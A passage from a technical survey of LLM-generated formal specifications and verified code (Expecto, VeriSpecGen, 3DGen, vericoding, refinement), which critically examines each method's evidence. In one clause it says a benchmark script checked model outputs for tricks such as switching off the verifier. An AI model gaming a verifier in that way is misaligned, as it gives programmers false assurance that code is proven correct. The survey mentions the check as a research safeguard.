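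Endres and colleagues tested the method on real faults from Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from Java projects that includes the faulty and repaired code for each bug. The models saw the comments in the source file but not the bug report. For example, the comment on a text-wrapping function gave the maximum number of characters per line. GPT-4 turned this into an assertion that no line is longer than the maximum, and the faulty code violated it. The generated postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight.

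That figure became the standard evidence that models can write useful specifications, but it is generous. It pools ten attempts from each pairing of two models and two prompts, or 40 postconditions per function. The best single combination, in which GPT-4 was also shown the faulty code, caught 47 bugs (9%). The researchers counted a postcondition only if it rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code, which a programmer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have. In the best combination, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled and 39% accepted the repaired code, so nearly half of those that compiled would have raised a false alarm.

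Deriving the specification from the code instead of the English works worse for this purpose. Conditions inferred from faulty code tend to describe the fault as normal behaviour. Daikon, an older tool, runs a program many times and reports conditions that held in every run. Endres and colleagues applied it to 101 bugs that either their method or a rival test generator had caught. Daikon's conditions separated the faulty code from the repaired code in three cases, and in two of these the condition was wrong.

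### When one requirement depends on another

The one-shot method has the most trouble when a requirement contains other requirements. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems. A depot is a grid of n rows and m columns in which each cell is either empty or a wall. A bomb at row x and column y destroys every wall in that row and that column. The program must report whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it. The problem's one example is a depot that consists of a single wall, for which the answer is `(True, 1, 1)`.

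A correct answer of "possible" needs a valid position from which the bomb destroys every wall, and "impossible" is correct only if no such position exists. Both depend on what "destroys every wall" means, which depends on how the grid records a wall. Rows and columns are numbered from 1 in the answer but from 0 in the list that stores the grid.

Lee and Heo gave this puzzle to a model with both of Endres and colleagues' prompts. The base prompt produced a long assertion that reasonably tries every position for the bomb but applies the wrong test at each one. It should check that every wall is in the bomb's row or column. Instead, for each wall, it checks whether there is a wall where that wall's row crosses the bomb's column or where its column crosses the bomb's row. In a depot of two rows and two columns with a wall in every cell, any bomb leaves the diagonally opposite wall standing, so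 the right answer is "impossible". The assertion rejects that answer and accepts `(True, 1, 1)`.

The simple prompt produced this:

```python
assert (not possible) or (1 <= y <= n and 1 <= x <= m)
```

The assertion is too weak because a program that always answers "impossible" passes. It also confuses rows with columns, limiting x, which is a row, by the number of columns. This makes it too strict in a depot with one row and five columns, where it rejects a bomb at row 1, column 5, even though that bomb destroys everything.

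### Building the specification from the top down

Expecto, Lee and Heo's system, has the model write one small definition at a time. It keeps a worklist of *informal definitions*, each of which has a name, typed inputs and a description in English. At first the list has a single entry, `Spec`, whose description is the user's whole request. Expecto then repeats four steps:

1. It takes an informal definition from the list and asks the model to formalise it. The prompt tells the model to avoid one complex definition and to introduce simpler helpers, which can stay in English for now.
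2. It checks the new definition for errors of syntax and type, and then against the user's examples.
3. If a check fails, it sends the definition back to the model with the error, up to three times.
4. If the checks succeed, it keeps the definition and adds the helpers to the worklist.

The process ends when nothing is left in English or Expecto reaches a limit on the number of attempts. For the bomb puzzle, the model first formalises `Spec` and leaves two helpers in English, `ValidPos` and `WipesAll`. Formalising `WipesAll` then calls for a third helper, `IsWall`. In slightly simplified notation, the finished specification is:

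```
Spec(possible, x, y):
    if possible:   ValidPos(x, y) and WipesAll(x, y)
    otherwise:     no valid position (r, c) has WipesAll(r, c)

ValidPos(r, c):    1 <= r <= n  and  1 <= c <= m
WipesAll(r, c):    every (i, j) with IsWall(i, j) has i+1 == r or j+1 == c
IsWall(i, j):      (i, j) is inside the grid and depot[i][j] == "*"
```

The difficult part is checking a specification that is still partly in English, because `Spec` cannot be evaluated on the user's example while `WipesAll` is only a description. Expecto therefore passes the formula to an SMT solver with `WipesAll` as an *uninterpreted function*, which can behave in any way as long as equal inputs give equal outputs. If no behaviour for `WipesAll` makes the specification agree with the example, the mistake must be in the part already formalised.

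Suppose the model has counted from 0 and defined `ValidPos(r, c)` as `0 <= r < n and 0 <= c < m`. In the user's example, n, m, x and y are all 1 and the answer is "possible", so `Spec` becomes:

```
(0 <= 1 < 1)  and  (0 <= 1 < 1)  and  WipesAll(1, 1)
```

The first two conditions are false because 1 is not less than 1, so the formula is false however `WipesAll` behaves. Expecto sends `ValidPos` back for repair with the failed example before the model starts on `WipesAll`. With the correct definition, the first two conditions become `1 <= 1 <= 1`, and the solver can satisfy the rest by making `WipesAll(1, 1)` true.

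Passing this check shows only that the examples don't contradict the definition. A one-cell depot looks the same with its rows and columns swapped, so this example can't reveal that the simple prompt's assertion confuses them. The check also catches some mistakes late. If the model forgot to add 1 in `WipesAll`, the definition would pass at first, because the solver could treat `IsWall` as false everywhere. The conflict would appear only once the model had formalised `IsWall` correctly. Expecto would then request a repair of `IsWall`, the newest definition, even though the error was in `WipesAll`.

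Expecto can escape such dead ends by searching over alternatives. The model writes three candidates at each step, and Expecto continues with the partial specification that has the fewest definitions left in English. If that path fails, it can return to another. Users can run Expecto without examples, but the solver then checks only that the specification is neither contradictory nor true of everything.

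### How well Expecto works

Lee and Heo ran Expecto with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They tested it on HumanEval+ (the HumanEval problems with more tests), 127 problems from APPS, and 501 Java methods involved in 336 Defects4J bugs. They gave Expecto three correct examples for each HumanEval+ and APPS problem. For these problems, a specification counted as correct if it accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected more than half of a set of wrong outputs, which Lee and Heo made by shuffling outputs between inputs. For Defects4J, a specification had to accept all the behaviour that passed the project's tests and reject the bug at least once.

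| Benchmark | Method | Correct | Too strict only | Too weak only | Both faults, or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164) | Expecto | 103 | 15 | 42 | 4 |
| | Base prompt | 86 | 17 | 14 | 47 |
| | Simple prompt | 83 | 16 | 53 | 12 |
| APPS (127) | Expecto | 59 | 11 | 51 | 6 |
| | Base prompt | 24 | 61 | 17 | 25 |
| | Simple prompt | 21 | 26 | 62 | 18 |
| Defects4J (501) | Expecto | 42 | 24 | 401 | 34 |
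| | Base prompt | 6 | 53 | 224 | 218 |
| | Simple prompt | 14 | 95 | 220 | 172 |

(Lee and Heo use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri.)

Expecto wrote 1.20 to 2.81 times as many correct specifications as the two prompts did on the programming problems, and 3.0 to 7.0 times as many on Defects4J. The 7.0 figure comes from 42 methods versus 6, out of 501, so Expecto still failed to produce a correct specification that caught the bug for 92% of the methods.

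The two prompts are also a weak baseline, because the one-shot method has no repair step, while Expecto called the model about 19 times per HumanEval+ problem and 27 times per APPS problem. Lee and Heo also tested a version that writes the whole specification at once but has the same checks, examples and repairs as Expecto. It got 75 correct on HumanEval+ and 26 on APPS. Working from the top down without the search raised these to 86 and 43, with only about two more calls per problem, and adding the search raised them to 103 and 59. Splitting up the task therefore gave the largest improvement per extra model call.

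Expecto's remaining failures are mostly specifications that are too weak. It starts from a specification that accepts everything and adds constraints, and a correct example can expose a constraint that is too strict but never one that is missing. On APPS, adding the three examples raised the number of correct specifications from 40 to 59 and cut the number that were only too strict from 54 to 11, but the number that were only too weak rose from 25 to 51. Expecto can also use examples of wrong outputs, which would help catch missing constraints, but Lee and Heo note that users and benchmarks usually supply only correct ones.

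Rejections by Expecto's specifications are more credible than those by specifications from the base or simple prompt. On Defects4J, 66 Expecto specifications rejected the bug, and 42 of these accepted all the correct behaviour in the tests. The base prompt produced 59 specifications that rejected the bug, 6 of which accepted all the correct behaviour, and the simple prompt produced 109, of which 14 did.

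But tests can miss a specification that is too strict, and Lee and Heo's own showcase example from Defects4J seems to have one. The method computes binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose k things from n. Its documentation requires an exception if the result is too large for Java's 64-bit integers, and mentions that 66 is the largest n for which every coefficient fits. The model turned this remark about the worst case into a general rule, so Expecto's specification requires an exception for every n above 66. But there are 67 ways to choose one thing from 67, and the method correctly returns 67.

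Correct specifications can also be hard to read. Another APPS problem asks whether two squares intersect, one of them tilted by 45 degrees. Both one-shot prompts produced an assertion that only requires the answer to be "YES" or "NO", whatever the squares are. Expecto's specification does determine the correct answer, but it consists of eight definitions, one of which counts how many sides of a polygon a ray crosses. This is a standard way to test whether a point is inside a shape, so a reviewer still has to follow an algorithm. "Some point lies in both squares" would have stated the requirement in one line.

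### Tracing each failed test to a requirement

Expecto repairs whichever definition it wrote last. VeriSpecGen, the system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), instead records which part of the request each test is about. A model first splits the request into *atomic requirements*, English statements that each describe one property. For "find the most frequent element", there might be three: the list must not be empty, no other element may occur more often than the result, and ties must follow the stated rule.

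For each requirement, the model writes tests with correct outputs that the specification should accept, wrong outputs that it should reject, and invalid inputs that its precondition should exclude. VeriSpecGen labels every test with the requirements it concerns. The model then writes the specification in Lean, with a separate clause for each requirement if possible. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the specification classifies each test correctly. If Lean can do neither, a model judges that test.

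Suppose the first draft omits the rule for ties. In the list [1,2] each number occurs once, and the omitted rule makes 1 the right answer, but the draft also accepts 2. The failed test is labeled with the tie rule, so the repair prompt contains that requirement and that test, and the model can change only one clause. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests intended to break the specification, and if any of them do, another round of repairs begins.

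Ye and colleagues measured the result on Verina, a benchmark that scores models on writing Lean code and Lean specifications from English descriptions. The score for specifications is the percentage that pass Verina's own tests, which VeriSpecGen never sees. For two of the models they also measured what each part of the method contributes:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
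| One attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revision on the model's own judgement | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revision with tests, but no list of requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen without the final hostile tests | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

Tests alone made the smaller model's specifications worse, apparently because it couldn't identify from a failed test which part to change and broke parts that had been right. Once it also had the requirement behind each failure, its score rose far above the starting point. Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 21 points (50.7 to 72.0), the largest Qwen model gained 32 (36.7 to 68.5), and one with four billion parameters gained only 7 (15.8 to 23.0).

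The score of 86.6 is high, given that Ye and colleagues note that leading models were struggling with this task a year earlier on benchmarks such as Verina and CLEVER. Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, so newer models would probably do better, with or without the method. The success rate is lower on harder problems. Ye and colleagues also ran VeriSpecGen with Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 contest problems, with at most ten rounds of repair instead of 25, and it completed a specification for 6,842 of them (57%). A specification counted as completed if it passed the system's own checks, which is an easier standard than passing checks written by someone else.

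They used those 6,842 runs to train smaller models. Training on the finished specifications alone raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's one-attempt score only from 29.4 to 30.4, and the four-billion-parameter model got worse. Training on the intermediate steps as well, including the lists of requirements and the repairs, raised the larger model's score to 47.6 and the smaller model's from 14.7 to 30.3. Ye and colleagues conclude that models learn more from seeing how a specification gets corrected than from the finished specification. They may be right, but the second training set was also 18 times the size of the first, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of its size.

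VeriSpecGen's tests with wrong outputs address Expecto's main weakness because they can expose a specification that is too weak. To make these tests, the system needs the right outputs, which it gets by running a program that carries out the task. In the Verina experiment, a model wrote that program from the same English description, so if it misread "remove duplicates", the tests would contain the same misreading. VeriSpecGen can find a mismatch between the specification and the model's reading of the request, but not between that reading and what the user meant. Ye and colleagues list human feedback as one possible replacement for the program.

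### From protocol documents to verified parsers

For some tasks, a standards body has written the English description and working software can supply the right answers. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) addresses one such task, writing parsers for network messages. A parser reads incoming bytes, which an attacker can choose, and decides whether they form a valid message. Linux's TCP header parser had been in use for nearly 20 years when developers fixed an out-of-bounds memory access in it in 2019.

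Internet standards describe message formats in documents called RFCs, in a mixture of English and diagrams. 3D is a domain-specific language for the same information, and it resembles type definitions in C. One optional part of a TCP header gives the largest segment of data that the sender will accept. After a byte that identifies the option comes a length, which must be 4, and then a two-byte number:

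```
typedef struct _MAX_SEG_SIZE {
  UINT8    Length { Length == 4 };
  UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
} MAX_SEG_SIZE;
```

A tool called EverParse compiles such a description into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages described and never reads memory that it shouldn't. Nobody has to write or review the parser, but a mistake in the 3D description becomes a mistake in the parser. If the description has `UINT16` instead of `UINT16BE`, the parser reads the two bytes in the wrong order. Fakhoury and colleagues' version of this fragment has no condition on `Length`, so it would accept an option that gives its length as 200.

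Writing 3D by hand is slow; about 5,000 lines for network protocols in Microsoft products, including Windows, took 18 months. The 3DGen system divides the work among three GPT-4 agents. One has the RFC, one has the 3D manual and writes the description, and one runs the tools and reports errors. To test a candidate description, 3DGen translates it into a formula and uses an SMT solver to generate packets that the description accepts and packets that it rejects, until the tests cover the description's branches. 3DGen then uses Wireshark, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic, to check whether each packet is valid. If the candidate's result differs from Wireshark's, 3DGen returns the packet to the agents.

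Fakhoury and colleagues made five attempts at each of 20 formats. For nine formats, at least one attempt agreed with Wireshark on every test packet. They attributed the failures on the other 11 to Wireshark, which doesn't enforce everything in the RFCs. For example, the RFC for the GRE protocol requires a version number of zero, but Wireshark also accepts other values, probably because a variant uses version 1. Two of the researchers went through the RFCs and corrected the verdicts on the test packets by hand. Every format then had at least one passing description, though for nine of the 11, only one of the five attempts passed.

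So the claim of success on all 20 formats depends on people who read the standards and overruled Wireshark. They made these corrections after seeing where the candidates disagreed with it, which may have favoured the candidates. Some of the rulings were debatable. For example, the RFC for RTP, a protocol for audio and video, states that it defines version two but, as Fakhoury and colleagues admit, doesn't clearly require a parser to reject other version numbers.

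For eight formats, more than one candidate description passed every test. 3DGen used the solver to look for a packet that one candidate accepts and another rejects, and it found one for seven of the eight. One description of ARP, which matches network addresses to devices, had an extra field at the end that absorbed any leftover bytes. The RFC has no such field, but the tests contained no packet with leftover bytes that should have been rejected. For the eighth format, the solver proved that the two candidates accept exactly the same packets. This kind of comparison is possible because 3D is a small language, and it is usually impractical for programs in a general-purpose language.

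EverParse's developers had already written 3D descriptions for seven of the formats. A comparison with the generated descriptions showed that three of the handwritten ones were wrong. In two other cases, the generated description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a constraint that the handwritten one had. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore warn against using 3DGen to copy an old tool's behaviour without thought.

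### What the user has to supply

The methods ask for quite different things:

| Method | What the user supplies | What can expose a mistake | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot postcondition | A description in English | Nothing before the assertion is in use | Either fault |
| Expecto | A description and, preferably, a few correct examples | A conflict with an example | Missing constraints |
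| VeriSpecGen | A description and the function's input and output types | Tests with outputs from a program | A misreading that the program shares |
| 3DGen | A standards document, sample packets, an existing tool and someone to settle disputes | A disagreement with the tool | Rules that neither the tool nor the tests cover |

3DGen gives the strongest guarantee for the finished code but also requires the most, and few programming tasks come with both a written standard and a working tool to consult. Lahiri argues that most users should start with tests for the points where a request is ambiguous, and take on the greater effort of full specifications only where they need the reliability.

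For "remove duplicates", a single example may be enough to settle whether to keep one copy of a repeated element or none. If the second user gives Expecto the example that [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4], the solver will reject any specification that requires a 2 in the result. The example that [1,2,3] should stay unchanged would be just as correct but useless, because both readings give that result. Users who don't know that their request has a second reading can't be expected to pick the right example. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the model's candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user about those inputs.

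## Do models write and review code better with a specification?

A model can read a finished specification in its prompt before writing code, a verifier can check the code against it and report errors for the model to repair, and a second model can use it to review the code. Studies that add a specification often also give the model more attempts, tests or time to search the codebase, so it can be hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the specification.

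### More explicit English

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave each of 72 people who had taken a requirements engineering course one of two Python tasks to complete with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One task was to suggest meeting times, and the other was to decide whether the available resources could meet a set of requests. Both descriptions left many details unspecified. For example, the meeting had to fall within "typical working hours", but the description didn't define them.

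A third of the participants could start prompting straight away. Another third first had to fill in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and Given-When-Then scenarios. The rest had a longer template that also asked for invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid answers. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program:

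| Written before prompting | Average tests failed (of 33) | Invariant tests failed | Edge-case tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 93% | 48% |
| Short template | 19.7 | 85% | 48% |
| Long template | 11.4 | 31% | 31% |

The short template made little difference, while the long one roughly halved the failures, but only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The three groups differed significantly in a plain comparison (p < 0.001), but the difference between the long template and no template was not significant after adjustment for the task and correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

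Neither template contained any information about the task. If the long one worked, it did so by making people answer questions they would otherwise have left to GPT-4o. Their answers counted as right only if they matched the hidden tests, which Onagh and Nayebi wrote from the task descriptions and "plausible domain rules". A programmer who knows what the code is for wouldn't have to guess these rules, so they might gain more from the long template.

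Onagh and Nayebi also rank the parts of a specification by how well they predict success. Functional requirements rank first, with 2.80 times the odds of passing a test, and acceptance criteria appear to do harm. The ranking probably means very little, because the long template, as printed, has a field for functional requirements but none for acceptance criteria, and the short template has the reverse. Comparing these parts is therefore mostly comparing the two groups, whose average scores give the same odds ratio of 2.80.

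Adding detail doesn't always help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) altered task descriptions by making precise words vague, deleting a constraint or adding typos, then compared the code that ten models wrote from the original and altered versions. On HumanEval, where a typical description is a sentence or two, the changes broke far more programs than they fixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems with long descriptions, they broke and fixed almost the same number.

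One reason is that long descriptions repeat information. A LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers in which no two different numbers add up to k. Akli and colleagues deleted the words "distinct positive", but the description still contained an example in which n is 2, k is 6 and the answer is 3. The example implies that the numbers must be distinct, because 1 + 1 would otherwise give a smaller sum.

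Deleting a constraint sometimes led to better code. Another problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a road network without loops. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. In the sample, the roads add up to 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. Given the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road, which is 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the upper limit on road length, the model used the right method. From reading the outputs, they guess that the limit, together with a warning about overflow, had led the model to a familiar but wrong solution. They found 69 problems on which damaged descriptions consistently helped several models.

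Requirements about the quality of code, rather than its results, seem to do little for correctness. Pereira and Garcia (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the HumanEval problems with a one-line request, such as "Avoid code smells in the implementation", or with a much fuller version based on an international standard for software quality. The fuller version reduced style warnings but did not reliably make programs more correct. For error handling, the pass rate on an extended set of tests fell slightly, perhaps because code that guards against bad input doesn't always return the exact output that a test expects. Giving the model the fuller version as JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose made almost no difference to correctness. GPT-5.4 solved 93% of the problems with a one-line request about performance, so HumanEval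 left little room for improvement.

### Specifications for larger programs

While HumanEval problems need only one short function, WiseSpec (Tian, 2026) is designed for changes to existing codebases. It starts from a task description, often a bug report, and collects related code. A model then writes requirements in structured English, with nine main fields and 17 subfields for matters such as architecture and implementation details. To check the requirements, WiseSpec has the model generate code and tests from them. If any test fails, WiseSpec classifies the problem as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, and has the model revise the requirements.

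Tian compared WiseSpec with three coding agents on 100 tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in software projects. WiseSpec solved more tasks than every rival in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 13 percentage points on average. But two of the rivals, Agentless and Trae-agent, did much worse than the third, Anthropic's Claude Code. Against Claude Code alone, the average gain was about 5 points:

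| Model | Benchmark | Claude Code: usable edits | Claude Code: solved | WiseSpec: usable edits | WiseSpec: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Lite | 72% | 36% | 100% | 39% |
| | Verified | 77% | 46% | 93% | 51% |
| | Pro | 84% | 24% | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen-Plus | Lite | 89% | 26% | 100% | 28% |
| | Verified | 80% | 33% | 98% | 37% |
| | Pro | 77% | 20% | 99% | 26% |

An edit is usable if it can be applied to the codebase. WiseSpec produced many more usable edits, but in four of the six rows a smaller share of them solved the task. For DeepSeek on the Lite version, half of Claude Code's usable edits worked, compared with 39% of WiseSpec's. More of the gain may therefore come from producing usable edits reliably than from better requirements. However, the tasks on which Claude Code failed to produce a usable edit may have been harder, which would inflate the share of its usable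 edits that worked. With Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, WiseSpec solved 56% of the Pro tasks and Claude Code 53%.

Tian didn't test WiseSpec without the requirements, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the effects of the code search, the generated tests and the repeated attempts. The requirements are also informal, and a misreading of the bug report can end up in both the code and the tests.

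ReDeFo goes further towards formal specifications but has less supporting evidence. *Requirements Development and Formalization for Reliable Code Generation* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a system of three agents. The Analyst refines the English requirements and designs the architecture, the Formalizer translates the requirements into logic, and the Coder writes and verifies the code. Human experts can review the work at each stage. The paper illustrates the system with control software that a spacecraft uses to find the sun. The software has four modes, and a model checker tests the rules for switching between them on a diagram of the system. A separate verifier checks the C code for each mode against its contract.

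Lu and colleagues present ReDeFo as a vision. They don't compare it with any other method or report how often it succeeds, and their one example shows only what the agents would produce. The model checker examines the diagram but not the C code that joins the modes, so the software could still switch modes incorrectly.

A pilot study by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering*, comes closer to comparing notations. Five language models wrote the business logic for three existing systems, ten times for each type of input, without feedback. The input was a prose description alone, a prose description with a model of the system's data, or a set of Given-When-Then scenarios with a data model.

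Adding the data model to the prose helped a great deal. In one system, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's test pass rate from 0% to 80%. This improvement probably had little to do with intent, because the business logic had to call existing functions whose names the prose didn't give. Calls to nonexistent functions made up 49% of all errors, and missed constraints made up 11.5%. A plain list of the functions worked better than the more abstract data model from which a tool had generated them.

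Given-When-Then scenarios led to a pass rate 6.8% lower on average than prose did when both came with a data model. This is surprising because each test corresponded to one of the scenarios, which should have given the scenarios an advantage. The results varied widely, and scenarios did better than prose in 14 of 30 combinations of model, system and modelling tool.

### Formal notation in the prompt

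*Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment with GPT-4 that comes closest to a direct comparison of coding with and without formal specifications. Given only the English descriptions of the HumanEval problems, GPT-4 wrote code that passed an enlarged set of tests for 128 of 164 problems (78%). When the English was supplemented with a formal precondition and postcondition, its code passed for 142 of 157 (90%).

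Cai and colleagues left out seven problems that they could not formalise. This omission doesn't explain the gap, because even if GPT-4 had failed all seven with English alone, it would have scored only 82% on the rest. But the English-only figure comes from an earlier study, which may have used a different version of GPT-4 or a different setup. GPT-4 had also translated only 115 of the 157 descriptions into specifications correctly, and people checked all of them. The improvement therefore partly reflects somebody working out exactly what each problem meant.

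The reverse comparison shows no benefit from adding English to a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 157 tasks in each of two languages. *Vericoding* is the paper's term for having a model write code from a formal specification, together with a proof that the code meets it. In Dafny, adding the English description lowered GPT-5's success rate from 76% to 69% but raised a small Gemini model's from 46% to 49%. On average, results were slightly worse with the English, though not significantly. If the formal specification already determines the answer, the English adds no information and may confuse the model. It might be more useful where the formal specification is too weak, but Bursuc and colleagues didn't test those tasks separately.

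### The loop of generating, verifying and repairing

A verifier can give the model feedback that it wouldn't get from the prompt. In Bursuc and colleagues' experiment, the model received a file with a specification and gaps for the code and proof. A script checked the completed file for tricks such as switching off the verifier, then ran the verifier on it. If verification failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

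Suppose the task is to add up a list of deposits in Dafny:

```dafny
function Sum(s: seq<int>, n: nat): int
  requires n <= |s|
{
  if n == 0 then 0 else Sum(s, n - 1) + s[n - 1]
}

method Total(s: seq<int>) returns (t: int)
  ensures t == Sum(s, |s|)
{
  t := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |s|
    invariant t == Sum(s, i)
  {
    t := t + s[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

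`Sum` defines the sum of the first n elements, and the `ensures` clause requires the method to return the sum of the whole list. A model might at first leave out the two `invariant` lines. The code would still add correctly, but the verifier would report that it couldn't prove the postcondition, because it uses only the invariants to determine the loop's effect on `t`.

With the two lines added, the verifier can check the loop one pass at a time. Before the loop, `t` is 0, which is the sum of the first 0 elements. Each pass adds the next element to `t`, so the second invariant stays true. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so the second invariant implies the postcondition.

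The model can't always tell from an error message what to change. If the loop stopped one element too early, the verifier would also report that it couldn't prove the postcondition, so the model has to work out whether to fix the code or the proof. Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote code easily but had more trouble with the proofs.

Their benchmark has over 2,100 scored tasks in each of three languages:

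| Language | Best single model | Solved by that model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus, for code in the language Rust | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues lead with the figures in the last column, but each of those combines up to 45 attempts on most tasks. The third column is more relevant to a programmer with one model. The figures differ between languages partly because the work differs. Dafny has whole numbers of unlimited size, while Verus also requires proof that a result fits into the computer's fixed-size integers. Lean proofs usually need more detailed guidance, and models have been trained on more Lean mathematics than Lean programs.

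Some of the solved tasks were easier than intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. The tasks are also small, with solutions that are typically under 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification did not predict difficulty well.

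These scores are from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better. On an older benchmark, where models are given the Dafny code and only have to add the missing proof steps, the best score had risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year. Researchers have also begun to test models on proofs in larger projects. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) combines the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, in which models complete and repair Lean proofs within an existing code repository.

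Bursuc and colleagues' main results don't include first-attempt scores, so we can't tell from them how much the error messages helped. Five attempts without feedback would also succeed more often than one. Feedback can even do harm, as Ye and colleagues found when a small model made its specifications worse by revising them after failed tests.

### Refinement

A verifier normally checks a program after the model has written all of it. *Refinement* instead builds the program from the specification in small steps. Each step replaces a specification with something closer to code, and any program that satisfies the new version must also satisfy the old one.

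The rules for these steps are older than language models. If P is what is true at the start and Q is what must be true at the end, the main ones are:

- **Sequence:** choose a halfway condition M, then write one piece of code that gets from P to M and another that gets from M to Q.
- **Assignment:** use `x = E` if P guarantees that Q will be true when x has the value E.
- **Alternation:** choose a test, then solve the problem separately for inputs that pass it and inputs that fail it.
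- **Iteration:** repeat a step that keeps some condition true until the loop's test fails, and show that the loop must end.

Cai and colleagues' example is a program that finds the square root of N to within a margin e. The specification assumes that N is at least zero and e is positive. It asks for two numbers x and y with x² ≤ N < y² and y ≤ x + e, so that the root lies between x and y and these are close together. Written in Python, the finished program is:

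```python
x, y = 0, N + 1
while y > x + e:
    m = (x + y) / 2
    if m * m > N:
        y = m
    else:
        x = m
```

The first step uses the sequence rule, with x² ≤ N < y² as the halfway condition. The program therefore has to find any two numbers on either side of the root and then bring them closer together.

For the first part, the model proposes 0 and N + 1 as the lower and upper limits. By the assignment rule, this is correct if 0 ≤ N < (N + 1)², which is true for every nonnegative N. When GPT-4 wrote a square-root program in one go, it used N as the upper limit. That choice would fail the rule's condition for N = 0.25, whose root is 0.5. When Cai and colleagues told GPT-4 that its limit was wrong for numbers below 1, it wrote a new program that never finished for N = 5.

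The second part is a loop that keeps x² ≤ N < y² true. It takes the midpoint m of x and y and uses the alternation rule. If m² is greater than N, m can safely replace y, and otherwise x. Each pass halves the distance between x and y, so with exact arithmetic the loop must end.

Computers don't have exact arithmetic, though. For N = 10²⁰ and e = 0.0000001, x and y would become neighbouring numbers in the computer's usual format while still more than e apart, so the loop would run forever. Cai and colleagues add a check that the distance between x and y keeps shrinking. They also accept some programs as partially correct without a proof that the programs finish.

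In the tool LLM4PR, the model chooses a rule and supplies the missing part, such as the halfway condition or the new value. The tool works out the conditions that make the step valid and passes them to automatic provers. If the proof fails, the model tries again, and after repeated failures the tool goes back to the previous step. An error therefore concerns one small decision instead of a whole program.

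LLM4PR passed the enlarged tests on 150 of the 157 problems (96%), while GPT-4 passed on 142 when given the same formal specifications without refinement. Cai and colleagues had also trained their version of GPT-4 on examples from a textbook about refinement, which may explain some of the eight additional passes. The formal specification made a larger difference than the refinement, at least on problems this short.

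### AI review without a specification

AI review tools often have only the code and a short description of the change. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that such a review is circular because it "checks code against itself, not against intent". If the same model or a related one wrote the code, the reviewer is likely to have the same blind spots. A model from another company may have different ones, but it still has no independent statement of what the code should do. Zietsman recommends executable specifications, such as Given-When-Then scenarios that run as tests, with AI review reserved mainly for structure and architecture.

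He tested this in three experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted fault apiece. Every model reviewed each function five times without a specification. The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found the fault in all 25 reviews.

The faults in the second experiment were violations of conventions in fields such as tax and finance. Claude found three of them in all five reviews and a fourth in four of the five. It never noticed that a function for estimating interest rates didn't use the standard method in bond markets. In all five reviews of that function, it raised a concern about the order of the data but declared the code correct.

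For the third experiment, Zietsman chose more obscure conventions and used four review tools. He ran one of them, OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4. Amazon Q also uses a Claude model, so the four tools cover only three model families. The table gives the number of reviews, out of five, that found the fault:

| What the function handles | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
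| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and all five of Claude's reviews described the swapped times as the official rule. None of the tools applied the rule that certain codes for external causes of injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis.

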